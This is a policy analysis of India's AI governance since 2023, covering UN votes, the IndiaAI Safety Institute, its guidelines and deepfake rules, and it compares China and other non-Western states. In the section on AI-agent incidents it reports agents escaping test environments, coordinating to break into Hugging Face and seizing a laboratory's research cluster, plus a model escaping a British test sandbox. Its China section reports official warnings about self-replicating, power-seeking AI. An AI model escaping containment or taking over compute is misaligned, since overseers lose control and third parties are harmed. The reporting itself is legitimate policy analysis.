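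The First Committee approved that resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The United States voted against it after supporting the 2024 version. This change followed Donald Trump's return to office, not a decline in the danger of military AI. A single vote, including India's, therefore isn't good evidence of a settled view of the technology.

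On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* describes it as a new text. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, which was much less support than the resolutions on autonomous weapons received. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, sees the result as a split between nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states. Nuclear powers have at least as much reason as others to fear a false alarm that software makes worse, but they don't want other countries to regulate their arsenals and procedures.

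India's usual caution about arms control probably also contributed to its resistance in 2023. On the day it opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons, it abstained in votes on the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions and on the Arms Trade Treaty, none of which concerns AI. It defended its position on mines by citing the "legitimate defence requirements" of states with long borders.

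Pakistan also cited its long borders when it abstained on landmines and cluster munitions, but it supported the resolution on autonomous weapons and asked for binding rules. Its delegate said the challenges from military AI were large enough to require a response across the UN. Pakistan may believe that these weapons are more dangerous than mines. It may also expect India, which has a larger economy and software industry, to build them first, in which case a ban would protect Pakistan by denying India that advantage.

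## India's laws, institutions and official warnings since the summit

Between the Bletchley summit and December 2026, India bought a great deal of computing power for AI, announced a safety institute, wrote voluntary guidelines and made binding rules on deepfakes. It did not pass a general law on AI. As late as December 2025 the government said India did not need one, but in October 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, still the IT minister, said the country needed such a law.

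The table compares the main measures. A crore is ten million, so Rs 20.46 crore is about 205 million rupees, or $2.5 million at the early 2024 exchange rate.

| Measure | Legal force | Power over AI companies | Budget | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory on AI models, March 2024 | Advice tied to existing internet law | Prior permission, dropped after two weeks | None | Unreliable answers, bias, elections |
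| Safe & Trusted AI pillar, March 2024 | Spending programme | None | Rs 20.46 crore over five years | Bias, privacy, opaque systems |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute, January 2025 | No known statute | None known | Projects come under the pillar | Mostly present harms |
| AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | Voluntary | None beyond existing laws | No known separate budget | Mostly present harms |
| Rules on AI-generated content, 2026 | Binding | Labelling and tracing of content | Not applicable | Deepfakes |

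### The permission rule that lasted two weeks

On 1 March 2024 the IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before they offered Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Platforms also had to warn users that such a model might be wrong and make sure AI did not discriminate or threaten the integrity of elections. A general election was weeks away, and Google's Gemini chatbot had just angered the government with its answer to a question about whether Narendra Modi was a fascist.

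Start-up founders protested, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, said the rule applied only to large platforms. On 15 March the ministry issued a new advisory that dropped the need for permission but still required warnings to users.

For those two weeks, India claimed more power over AI models than Britain, whose testing agreement was voluntary. The advisory had little to do with frontier risk, however. It was aimed at models that give unreliable answers, but a model can also be dangerous when its answers are accurate, for example if it gives a terrorist correct instructions for making a nerve agent. The ministry also set no test that a model had to pass. The advisory's legal basis was weak, because it was not a law and it was doubtful that platforms' duties under the internet law of 2000 extended to a licence for software. The government's quick retreat shows how much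 weight it gave to industry's objections, even on a subject as close to its interests as an election.

### Rs 20 crore for safety

The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, the country's main AI programme, on 7 March 2024, between the two advisories. The mission has a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years, according to *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report that parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology presented on 30 March. Computing power gets 44 per cent of the budget and the Safe & Trusted AI pillar gets 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the amount for overheads and contingencies.

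By early 2026 the mission offered more than 38,000 specialised AI chips at less than a third of the price charged elsewhere. It had allocated their users subsidies of about Rs 1,085 crore, 53 times the five-year budget for safety. The comparison is a little unfair, because chips are expensive and safety research mainly needs people. But India's safety budget is also small compared with that of Britain's first taskforce on AI safety, which had £100 million, roughly fifty times as much.

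The pillar pays for research projects, self-assessment checklists for developers, and guidelines. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Accountability and Audit Mechanisms for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an answer to a member of parliament, lists the themes of the first eight projects, which include reducing bias, protecting privacy, explaining how AI systems reach decisions, and developing tools to audit algorithms. The government chose five more projects from over 400 proposals in a second call, according to AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI*.

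None of the eight themes is about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, but one of them, machine unlearning, could help against misuse. It removes the influence of particular data, usually someone's personal details, from a trained model. Researchers can use the same methods to remove knowledge of dangerous pathogens.

### A network instead of a laboratory

The December record of the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, shows that the government consulted companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies about the scope and operating model of a safety institute. The government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute at the end of January 2025. It describes a "hub and spoke" design in IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), with universities, research institutes and companies joining a hub inside the IndiaAI Mission and taking up projects under the safety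 pillar. Vaishnaw called the institute a "virtual network" at an event before the New Delhi summit, according to Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*.

Official accounts differ on whether the institute exists yet. IndiaAI, in a call for partners, says the government has established it. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology reports in one sentence that the institute "has been launched" and in the next that it "will be set up". The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary from the month before, lists it among the new national institutions that the Guidelines recommend. Most likely, the hub exists as an office and a grants programme, and the rest has not yet been set up. The size of its staff is unclear.

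Britain's institute is a single public body that employs its own testers. It had tested five AI models by August 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank. The same article describes an international network of such institutes, which grew out of a statement made at the Seoul summit by the European Union and ten countries, not including India.

The two designs suit different work. To test whether an unreleased model can help someone build a biological weapon, an institute needs the developer's trust, secure computers, staff with security clearances and a team that can repeat the test on the next model a few months later. These are hard to spread across a dozen universities, and a company is unlikely to give each university an unreleased model. A network is better at finding out how a released model behaves across India's many languages and social groups, because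 the people who know them already live across the country.

AI4Bharat, a laboratory at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, is doing that second kind of work, though it is not clear whether it belongs to the institute's network. According to *Marking benchmarks*, a July 2026 article in IIT Madras's magazine Shaastra, the laboratory's researchers were preparing a set of tests for safety and usefulness in Indian conditions. One question in the article is whether a model built in the West would recognise a typical Indian fraud or a suspicious request for details from Aadhaar, the national identity system.

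The ministry's case for the institute, as put to the parliamentary committee, went beyond bias and fraud. It said that AI systems are hard to govern when their "capabilities and emergent risks" are poorly understood, and that there were no accepted systems for evaluating them. Britain made much the same argument for its own institute. But the ministry's examples of risk were bias, misuse, unintended consequences and misinformation, and it has funded projects on the same kinds of risk.

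The Indian institute is not publicly known to have tested a frontier model. Its known output is the research projects, which the ministry had started choosing before it announced the institute. On 1 October 2026, twenty months after the government said it had created an AI safety institute, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* called for India to create one. The article defines such institutes as organisations that test models for risk and develop the science of measuring it, a definition that a programme of grants does not meet. It warns that if India waits, "others will define what AI safety means for the developing world".

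### The Guidelines and what they leave out

An advisory group under the government's principal scientific adviser set up a subcommittee on AI governance on 9 November 2023, a week after the Bletchley summit, though the timing may be a coincidence. The subcommittee's work led to the India AI Governance Guidelines, which the IT ministry released on 5 November 2025.

The Guidelines rest on seven principles that the government calls "Sutras", including trust, accountability, "Innovation over Restraint", and "Safety, Resilience & Sustainability". They also recommend a governance group to coordinate policy and a committee of experts to advise it. The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told the Rajya Sabha on 19 December 2025 that the Guidelines create no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies, rely on existing laws and sectoral regulators, and state that no general AI law is needed "at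 this stage". The Press Information Bureau reported his answer under a headline that makes the Guidelines sound like a prohibition, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025).

A bank that uses AI to refuse loans is therefore still accountable to the banking regulator, and a company that leaks personal data is still subject to the data protection law. No existing regulator is responsible for checking whether a general-purpose model has dangerous capabilities, so the Guidelines have nothing to rely on for frontier risk.

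Prasada listed the dangers as bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency, much as ministers had in parliament in 2023. The parliamentary committee's summary of the Guidelines adds deepfakes and misinformation. The committee also records that the government still approaches AI "through the prism" of user harm, so it kept Chandrasekhar's doctrine after he left the ministry. These two summaries cannot cover everything in a long document, but they show which parts officials chose to tell parliament about.

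Members of parliament did not get full answers to some of their more searching questions about AI. On 3 December 2025, Vishnu Dayal Ram asked whether any independent bodies audited AI systems that handle personal data. The ministry replied that the new data protection law requires the most significant users of such data to appoint an independent auditor, but it did not name any public body that audits AI. The parliamentary committee's recommendations on the safety institute only asked the ministry for details of the institute's work.

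### Binding rules for deepfakes

The government has made specific binding rules for only one AI danger, deepfakes. The rules, which took effect in 2026, require platforms to use technical measures against unlawful AI content, label the AI content they allow, and attach data that lets others trace its origin. A platform that fails to do so loses its legal protection from liability for what users post, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

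Prasada told parliament on 29 July 2026 that whether a chatbot counts as a platform under the law depends on what it does. The rules may therefore cover a video-sharing site more clearly than the AI model that made the video.

Two bills would go further than the government has. One, from December 2025, would create a national ethics and accountability framework for AI in decision-making and surveillance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill*. The other, described in Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence (Human Health and Medical Education) Regulation Act 2026*, reached the upper house in February 2026 and covers AI in medicine. Both reached parliament on a Friday, the usual day for bills from individual members, so they are probably bills of that kind, which almost never become law in India. From their subjects, both appear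 to address present harms.

### Warnings about banks, fraud and elections

In 2026 the economic side of the government sounded more worried about AI than the IT ministry had. *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026), a Business Standard column by Lalitagauri Kulkarni, reports that the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, identified AI as a new form of operational risk in its Financial Stability Report. Operational risk is the danger of loss from failed systems, human error or outside attack. Kulkarni connects the warning to frontier AI, which she says makes it easier, faster and cheaper to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Part of the alarm is her own, because calling AI in general an operational risk is a weaker claim than calling frontier models a threat to the financial system.

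The finance ministry described other dangers to the parliamentary committee. Banks increasingly depend on a few outside suppliers, and if many of them use similar models, they may all misjudge the same borrowers at once, which would be a problem for the whole financial system rather than a single bank. The ministry also complained that nobody can fully interpret these models. An ordinary model could cause these problems without a malicious user or a loss of control.

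Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman called AI a double-edged sword in September 2026. She warned that people could use advanced systems for cyberattacks, fraud, manipulating public opinion and interfering in elections, according to Chatterjee's *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*. All four are forms of misuse, which Modi had also warned about in his December 2023 speech, though he mentioned terrorists and she did not. She is a senior minister outside the IT ministry, so her remarks suggest that concern about misuse had spread within the cabinet.

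India's cybersecurity agency published an advisory on chatbots in May 2023, ran an exercise with Southeast Asian countries on AI-enabled attacks in October 2024, and published an advisory on deepfakes that November. The home ministry told the committee that criminals were using AI to clone voices, build fake banking apps and spread malicious software that adapts to its target.

Officials were much calmer about jobs. The committee asked the IT ministry about job losses three times, and each time the ministry replied mainly with training schemes and forecasts of growth. Its top civil servant cited an estimate of 4.7 million new technology jobs by 2027. India's IT industry employs about 5.4 million people.

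### The AI-agent incidents

In the summer of 2026, several American companies disclosed that AI agents, systems that pursue a goal and take actions with little human supervision, had broken out of their test environments. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) describes the worst of these incidents. During a security test at one leading laboratory, roughly 1,200 agents sent one another over 70,000 messages, and about 700 worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company whose platform holds much of the world's open AI research. Days later, agents gained control of one of the laboratory's research clusters. The laboratory took about two months to understand what had happened, and needed a disclosure from Hugging Face to do so.

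The incidents were a loss of control in a fairly literal sense, and they tested whether the Indian government would start to discuss that risk. At first it did not. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reports that in late September the government still maintained there was no reason to slow the country's AI efforts, because India was concentrating on applications and on models tailored to people's needs. This reasoning concerned Indian developers, but the incidents had happened in American laboratories.

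Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the committee that drafted the Guidelines, so his criticism carries unusual weight. He and Joshi call the Guidelines thoughtful but say India still needs experts whose main job is to "independently measure, monitor and inspect". They ask for independent checks of AI systems, rules that give different users different levels of access, and compulsory reporting of incidents. Compulsory reporting would matter most to India, because its government learned about the break-in from American companies and investigators. Without a duty to report, the next company might not disclose an incident.

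### From no law to a promised law

The government had begun to change its position on legislation before the details of those incidents were public. In early July, the IT ministry's top civil servant said that AI needed serious thought and further measures, and that work on a new law would begin soon, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *AI की बढ़ती ताकत के बीच सरकार अब बड़ा कदम* (2026).

On 8 October, Vaishnaw officially promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that he called "safety related to AI use" its most important subject and spoke at some length about deepfakes, which he said lead people into "believing wrong things". Most of what he said would have been unsurprising in 2023. He still wanted industry to take the main responsibility for the risks, and he still asked for a "techno-legal"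 solution, his term for a mixture of technical tools and rules.

Vaishnaw went further on 23 October, saying that AI's risks had crossed a threshold and the time had come for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) places the remark at the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi and notes that the government had seen no need for such a law months earlier. Vaishnaw's own position had changed even more. Before the New Delhi AI summit, he had contrasted India with countries that believe "a law will ensure safety".

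The consultation paper did not appear in November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the delay on progress in the most advanced models, at a time of worldwide concern about AI and encryption. This is the best sign so far that frontier AI, and not only deepfakes, is influencing Indian legislation. It is a modest sign, because the ministry had missed its own deadline and this was a convenient explanation. The consultation has not begun, so a government bill is probably at least months away.

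### Indian reactions to the American accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact on AI safety. Indian industry experts told the news agency PTI that India should not copy it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026). They wanted a framework that suits India's languages, its scale and an industry that mostly builds applications. They said it should involve everyone with a stake in AI and deal with risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks, but disagreed about whether voluntary measures would be enough.

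India would have gained little from copying the accord. The American accord binds the companies that build frontier models, if only morally. An Indian version would mostly bind companies that pay to use those models, and India cannot enforce a promise that OpenAI makes to the American president. Although the accord was about superintelligence, the experts in India discussed more familiar risks, such as fake videos and hacking.

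Two people in the industry gave opposing views in Business Standard six days before the signing. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, technology chief of the testing company AiEnsured, wanted binding oversight of frontier AI by a regulator "with actual teeth", which could demand tests, investigate incidents, order repairs and delay a release. He thought an industry body without such powers would only coordinate. He favoured voluntary standards for low-risk uses.

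Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs a company called TalentiFi-X, would keep rules for AI models voluntary but have binding rules for anyone who uses a model to make decisions about hiring, credit, insurance or public services. The two men both want enforceable rules for high-risk uses, and want India to be able to test AI independently. They disagree about whether an Indian regulator should have power over the model as well as over the bank or employer that uses it.

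### Light rules and the means to check

Mangalwedhe makes the better argument for light rules. He says India is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models, not a frontier trainer", so a blanket law would burden start-ups and the Indian offices of multinational companies without making the models safer. Such a law would not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) also think wider adoption and managing its consequences are a more immediate concern for India than an existential threat.

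He also says his view would change if an Indian laboratory trained a model at frontier scale, or if a system in use in India caused widespread harm. The first condition is some way off, though the IndiaAI Mission has chosen twelve groups to build Indian foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others use to build applications. The second is hard to apply, because a government that cannot examine AI systems may notice the harm only after it has spread.

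Mumbai lawyer Prashant Mali made the central opposing argument when he told Chatterjee that India may not build frontier models yet but "can certainly become the victim of one". A criminal with an AI agent can attack an Indian hospital from anywhere, and Indian banks may adopt a model based on the seller's assurances. Padmanabhuni adds that tests done outside India may miss failures that depend on Indian languages, accents, caste or religion.

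Dependence also puts India's access to advanced models at risk. Kulkarni recalls that in June 2026 the United States imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that Anthropic suspended access to them. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic restored access for more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions. An Indian bank that wanted to use such a model to find holes in its own software risked being shut out. Kulkarni concludes that India needs its own institutions to judge when a model is safe enough for Indian conditions.

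The argument for light laws is fairly strong, but it does not justify India's lack of testing. A government can test models without regulating them, as Britain's institute does by agreement with the companies, and Mangalwedhe himself puts independent testing ahead of new principles. India also has the money, since the whole safety pillar costs about 0.2 per cent of the IndiaAI Mission's budget.

Getting access to unreleased models is the harder problem, because companies can refuse to show them to India. But India has more bargaining power than almost any other country that buys its AI from abroad. The government told the parliamentary committee that India has more than 900 million internet users and is the world's second-largest online market. The government tried to use this bargaining power once, in March 2024, and gave up within two weeks.

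## What China and other non-Western governments have done since the summit

Outside India, the non-Western governments that have done the most about frontier risk since 2023 are China, South Korea, Japan and Singapore. China has described loss of control in official guidance and begun to write rules for AI agents. South Korea, Japan and Singapore have each set up an AI safety institute, and South Korea has also put safety duties for the largest models into law. Governments in Africa, Latin America and the Gulf have focused mostly on present harms or on access to chips, data and skills.

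This ranking rests on governments' legal powers over AI companies and the projects they pay for, more than on their speeches.

### China's guidance on loss of control

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, first described a loss-of-control scenario in September 2024, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). An AI safety framework published under its guidance did not rule out that future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. A second version, a year later, added a sudden "leap" in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. A newer framework warns that AI progress may start to accelerate itself, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

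The first version appeared four months after the Seoul summit, where ministers signed a statement warning of models that copy themselves without permission. China did not sign the statement, but its regulator gave much the same warning in this document. China therefore probably declined to sign because of the other signatories or the venue rather than because it disagreed about the risk.

The frameworks are guidance and carry no penalties. China's binding rules on AI deal mainly with content. Since August 2023, companies whose generative AI could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and the output must reflect "core socialist values". Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. These rules protect the Communist Party as well as people who might mistake a deepfake for real footage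 or audio.

China's rules also give officials power over which chatbots reach the public. India claimed the same power in March 2024 but gave it up two weeks later. Chinese officials could use their power to check whether a model helps with biological weapons. But the 2023 rules exempt AI that has not been offered to the public, so they would not cover a model that evades its developer's controls inside the laboratory.

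In May 2026 the regulator issued joint guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and algorithm manipulation. This is the closest China has come to turning its scenario into duties for companies, although "operational loss of control" could equally mean an agent that wrongly deletes a customer's files or one that escapes.

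China has reason to worry about its own models. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of a restricted test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. China's counterpart to that institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing research bodies with no known power to demand a model for testing.

The state security minister, Chen Yixin, was more concerned about foreign models. In September 2026 he wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. According to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026), he listed six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime. Chen saw frontier AI as dangerous partly because Americans controlled it, which is a reason for China to build its own models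 faster.

China may later pass a general AI law. A foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August 2026 that the country was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation. On 3 November the economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These standards could fill the gap left by the 2023 rules because they could apply to a model during its training. But the government has not yet published them, and the planning agency's main job is economic growth.

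### What China offers other countries

In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and a year later it founded one in Shanghai, on the eve of the city's annual AI conference. Xi Jinping told the conference that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable" and compared it to a fine horse that must run fast and steadily, according to Xinhua's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026). The commentary adds that the horse may run wild without reins.

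Xi's specific promises were about access to AI. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses. It will also build centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union, ASEAN and BRICS, and help 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system. Xi also said that AI must stay under human control, as China had said since 2023, but the commentary lists no comparable offer on safety, such as places for model testers or a shared laboratory.

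Chinese state media have also published a more cautious view. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry", carried an interview with Yi Zeng, who had chaired a session at Bletchley. The interviewer was a commentator from People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. The Party evidently allows experts to argue for caution under their own names, but in September the government rejected American calls to slow down.

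### The warning in Qiushi

On 16 November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), went further than the regulator had. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival.

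The passage carries more weight than one writer's opinion because the Party's Central Committee publishes *Qiushi*, which regularly prints Xi's speeches, and officials read it to follow the Party's thinking. According to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Chinese officials and professors can probably now raise the subject with less fear of sounding eccentric or pro-American. The editors stood by the warning, repeating it eleven days later in a summary of the essay on the journal's website, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

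An expert commentary on the internet regulator's website had already linked the 2025 framework to threats to human survival. In 2024 the regulator had only declined to rule out a danger from future AI, but Qing Yuan describes signs of that danger in current models, without naming an incident.

The essay does not prove that Chinese policy has changed. jacquesthibs notes that some may read it as the journal's own view and that the essay does not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, which would make the scenario less like the one that worries Western researchers.

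The warning is also a very small part of the essay. It comes after passages on deepfakes of politicians, AI-driven attacks on water and power systems, and the danger that military algorithms will misjudge a situation and escalate a conflict. Much of the rest concerns inequality between countries. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures that put a few rich countries' share of large models at 87 per cent and their share of the industry's venture capital at 91 per cent, and blames "individual countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs.

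The essay's remedies are too modest for a threat to human survival. It asks for open-source safety tools, warning systems, unspecified red lines, and enough room for industry to experiment. It recommends that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and leave until later the harder ones, which surely include control of frontier models. It gives no agency new powers over AI companies and commits no money to testing their models, but Beijing doesn't usually announce regulations or budgets in a theory journal, so their absence doesn't mean that none are coming.

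### Talks with the United States

In May 2026, China and the United States held official talks on AI for the first time since 2024, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026). In September they held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

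The two sides announced this in almost the same words, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The main difference is that China wrote "AI" and the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for it. Neither side explained what counts as an incident.

The American position then shifted repeatedly. Trump said during the September visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. A week later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But on 10 November his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November and said the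 next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs. China's record of the meeting is short and gives little more detail, jacquesthibs adds.

Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers much more but is vaguer, since even a soldier who approves a list of targets in ten seconds takes part in the decision. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

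The incident channel may be the most useful result, but a government can only share incidents it knows about. The American laboratory behind the Hugging Face break-in took about two months to understand it. The accord that American companies signed in September creates no enforceable duties, IANS notes, so the US government depends on them to report a similar incident. The Chinese government would have to learn of one from companies such as Moonshot.

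The talks are good evidence that frontier risk now has Xi's attention, but not that China has accepted limits on its AI. It has publicly agreed only to talk, to send alerts and to keep humans involved in military decisions. China also benefits from being seen as one of two powers that settle the future of AI between themselves, even though it complains about exclusive groups.

### South Korea, Japan and Singapore

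South Korea has clearer legal power over frontier models than any other country in this group. Its AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations must identify, assess and reduce the risks throughout each model's life cycle, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the government. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country.

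The act covers present harms more fully. It sets duties for "high-impact" uses of AI, such as medical care, hiring and loans, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. Fines are capped at 30 million won (about $20,000) each, and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year. A fine of that size would matter little to an American laboratory, though it might care about its reputation in a rich market. A threshold based on computing power also excludes small models with dangerous capabilities.

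South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside a public electronics research institute. Its remit includes technical failures, misuse and loss of control. Of the three Asian countries with such institutes, only South Korea has a law imposing safety duties on the largest models.

Japan chose a lighter approach. It set up its AI safety institute in February 2024 within a government agency for information technology. The institute's evaluation guide includes toxic output, disinformation, fairness, privacy, security and robustness. "Toxic output" can include instructions for a weapon, but most of the list concerns the quality and fairness of ordinary products. The AI Promotion Act of May 2025 lets the government investigate harmful cases and give advice, but has no penalties. Its main purpose is to get more Japanese companies and researchers to develop and use AI.

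Singapore made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its safety institute in 2024. The institute has concentrated on how well models' safeguards work in different languages, which larger countries had neglected. With Japan, Kenya and other partners, it tested models in ten languages, including Swahili and the Indian language Telugu. The tests covered privacy violations, crime and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. They mostly concerned present harms and ordinary misuse, but a safeguard that fails in Swahili on these topics could also fail when someone asks about pathogens.

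Singapore has addressed frontier risk more directly through diplomacy. In 2025 it brought together researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions to agree on priorities for AI safety research, including how to keep control of very capable systems. As a small state that works with both Washington and Beijing, Singapore can host such meetings more easily than Japan or South Korea. By September 2026 it was considering an invitation to join China's new organisation, according to The Straits Times.

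### Brazil, Africa and the Gulf

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, where it was still under discussion a year later. Like the European Union's AI Act, the bill bans some uses of AI, imposes duties on high-risk ones such as hiring and credit, and adds duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. These last duties would give Brazil some power over frontier models, but the bill is mainly about discrimination, workers and creators' rights. In its 2024 AI plan, the government promised about 23 billion reais over several years, mostly for computing power, industry, training and public services.

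The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024. Its five focus areas are benefits, capabilities, minimising risks, investment and cooperation. The strategy does not bind the union's 55 members. In Kigali in April 2025, African governments endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which calls for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund from public, private and charitable sources. That sum is only a target, but no African government has set one of similar size for testing models.

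The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia can afford both access to AI and safety research, so their choices are better evidence of priorities than Rwanda's are. In May 2025 the UAE announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners, and Saudi Arabia launched Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. Neither country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and neither is known to have spent comparable sums on testing. Both may leave testing to the American companies whose chips and models they buy. The UAE's AI minister warned of a "big catastrophe" in 2023, but his government has since acted mainly as an investor.

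The table sets out the best evidence for each government or pair of governments.

| Government | Frontier risk | Present harms | Access to technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Guidance on loss of control; guidelines for agents | Binding rules on content and labels | Training and AI centres for developing countries |
| South Korea | Legal duties for the largest models; an institute | Duties for high-impact uses | Promotion of its own AI industry |
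| Japan | An institute; no binding rules | Evaluation guide; government advice | AI Promotion Act |
| Singapore | Research priorities; an institute | Tests in ten languages | Open-source testing tools |
| Brazil | A clause in an unfinished bill | Most of the same bill | A plan worth 23 billion reais |
| Kenya | Membership of the institutes' network | Part in the language tests | African Union strategy |
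| UAE, Saudi Arabia | Summit signatures | No major law identified | Large data centres and state-backed companies |

### Thigo's complaint in New Delhi

The declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026 did not contain the word "risk", but delegates discussed AI safety at length elsewhere at the summit. Ministers, heads of international bodies and safety experts met for a session called "International AI Safety Coordination". *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, from the Indian government agency NeGD, starts from the view that frontier AI is advancing faster than the institutions that govern it. It presents collective action as a way for developing economies to avoid remaining "rule-takers", and its main demand is a share in making the rules. It records no joint commitment.

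On 20 February, research groups from several regions launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and ITS Rio in Brazil. In a transcript in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), the network's leader, Urvashi Aneja, announces five projects, none of them about weapons or loss of control. The projects cover tests in many languages, a classification of harms to women, advice on government purchasing, evaluation methods, and AI for health workers.

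Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, called the international network of AI safety institutes "timely but also late". He said the Global South had "always been excluded" from discussions of safety, although it is often hit hardest by AI's effects. He also said Kenya was the network's only member from the Global South, which is true only if Singapore is not counted. Singapore belongs to the G77, the developing countries' group at the UN, but is richer than most of Europe. The network had no member from Latin America or South Asia when it first met in November 2024.

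Thigo argued that a seat is not enough. Researchers in poorer countries lack computing power and people trained to attack models to find their weaknesses, and usually have to test a model from the outside, without the developer's cooperation. He also objected that a handful of institutions decide which harms to measure, saying that "benchmarks are not neutral". If nobody tests for a harm, developers have little reason to prevent it.

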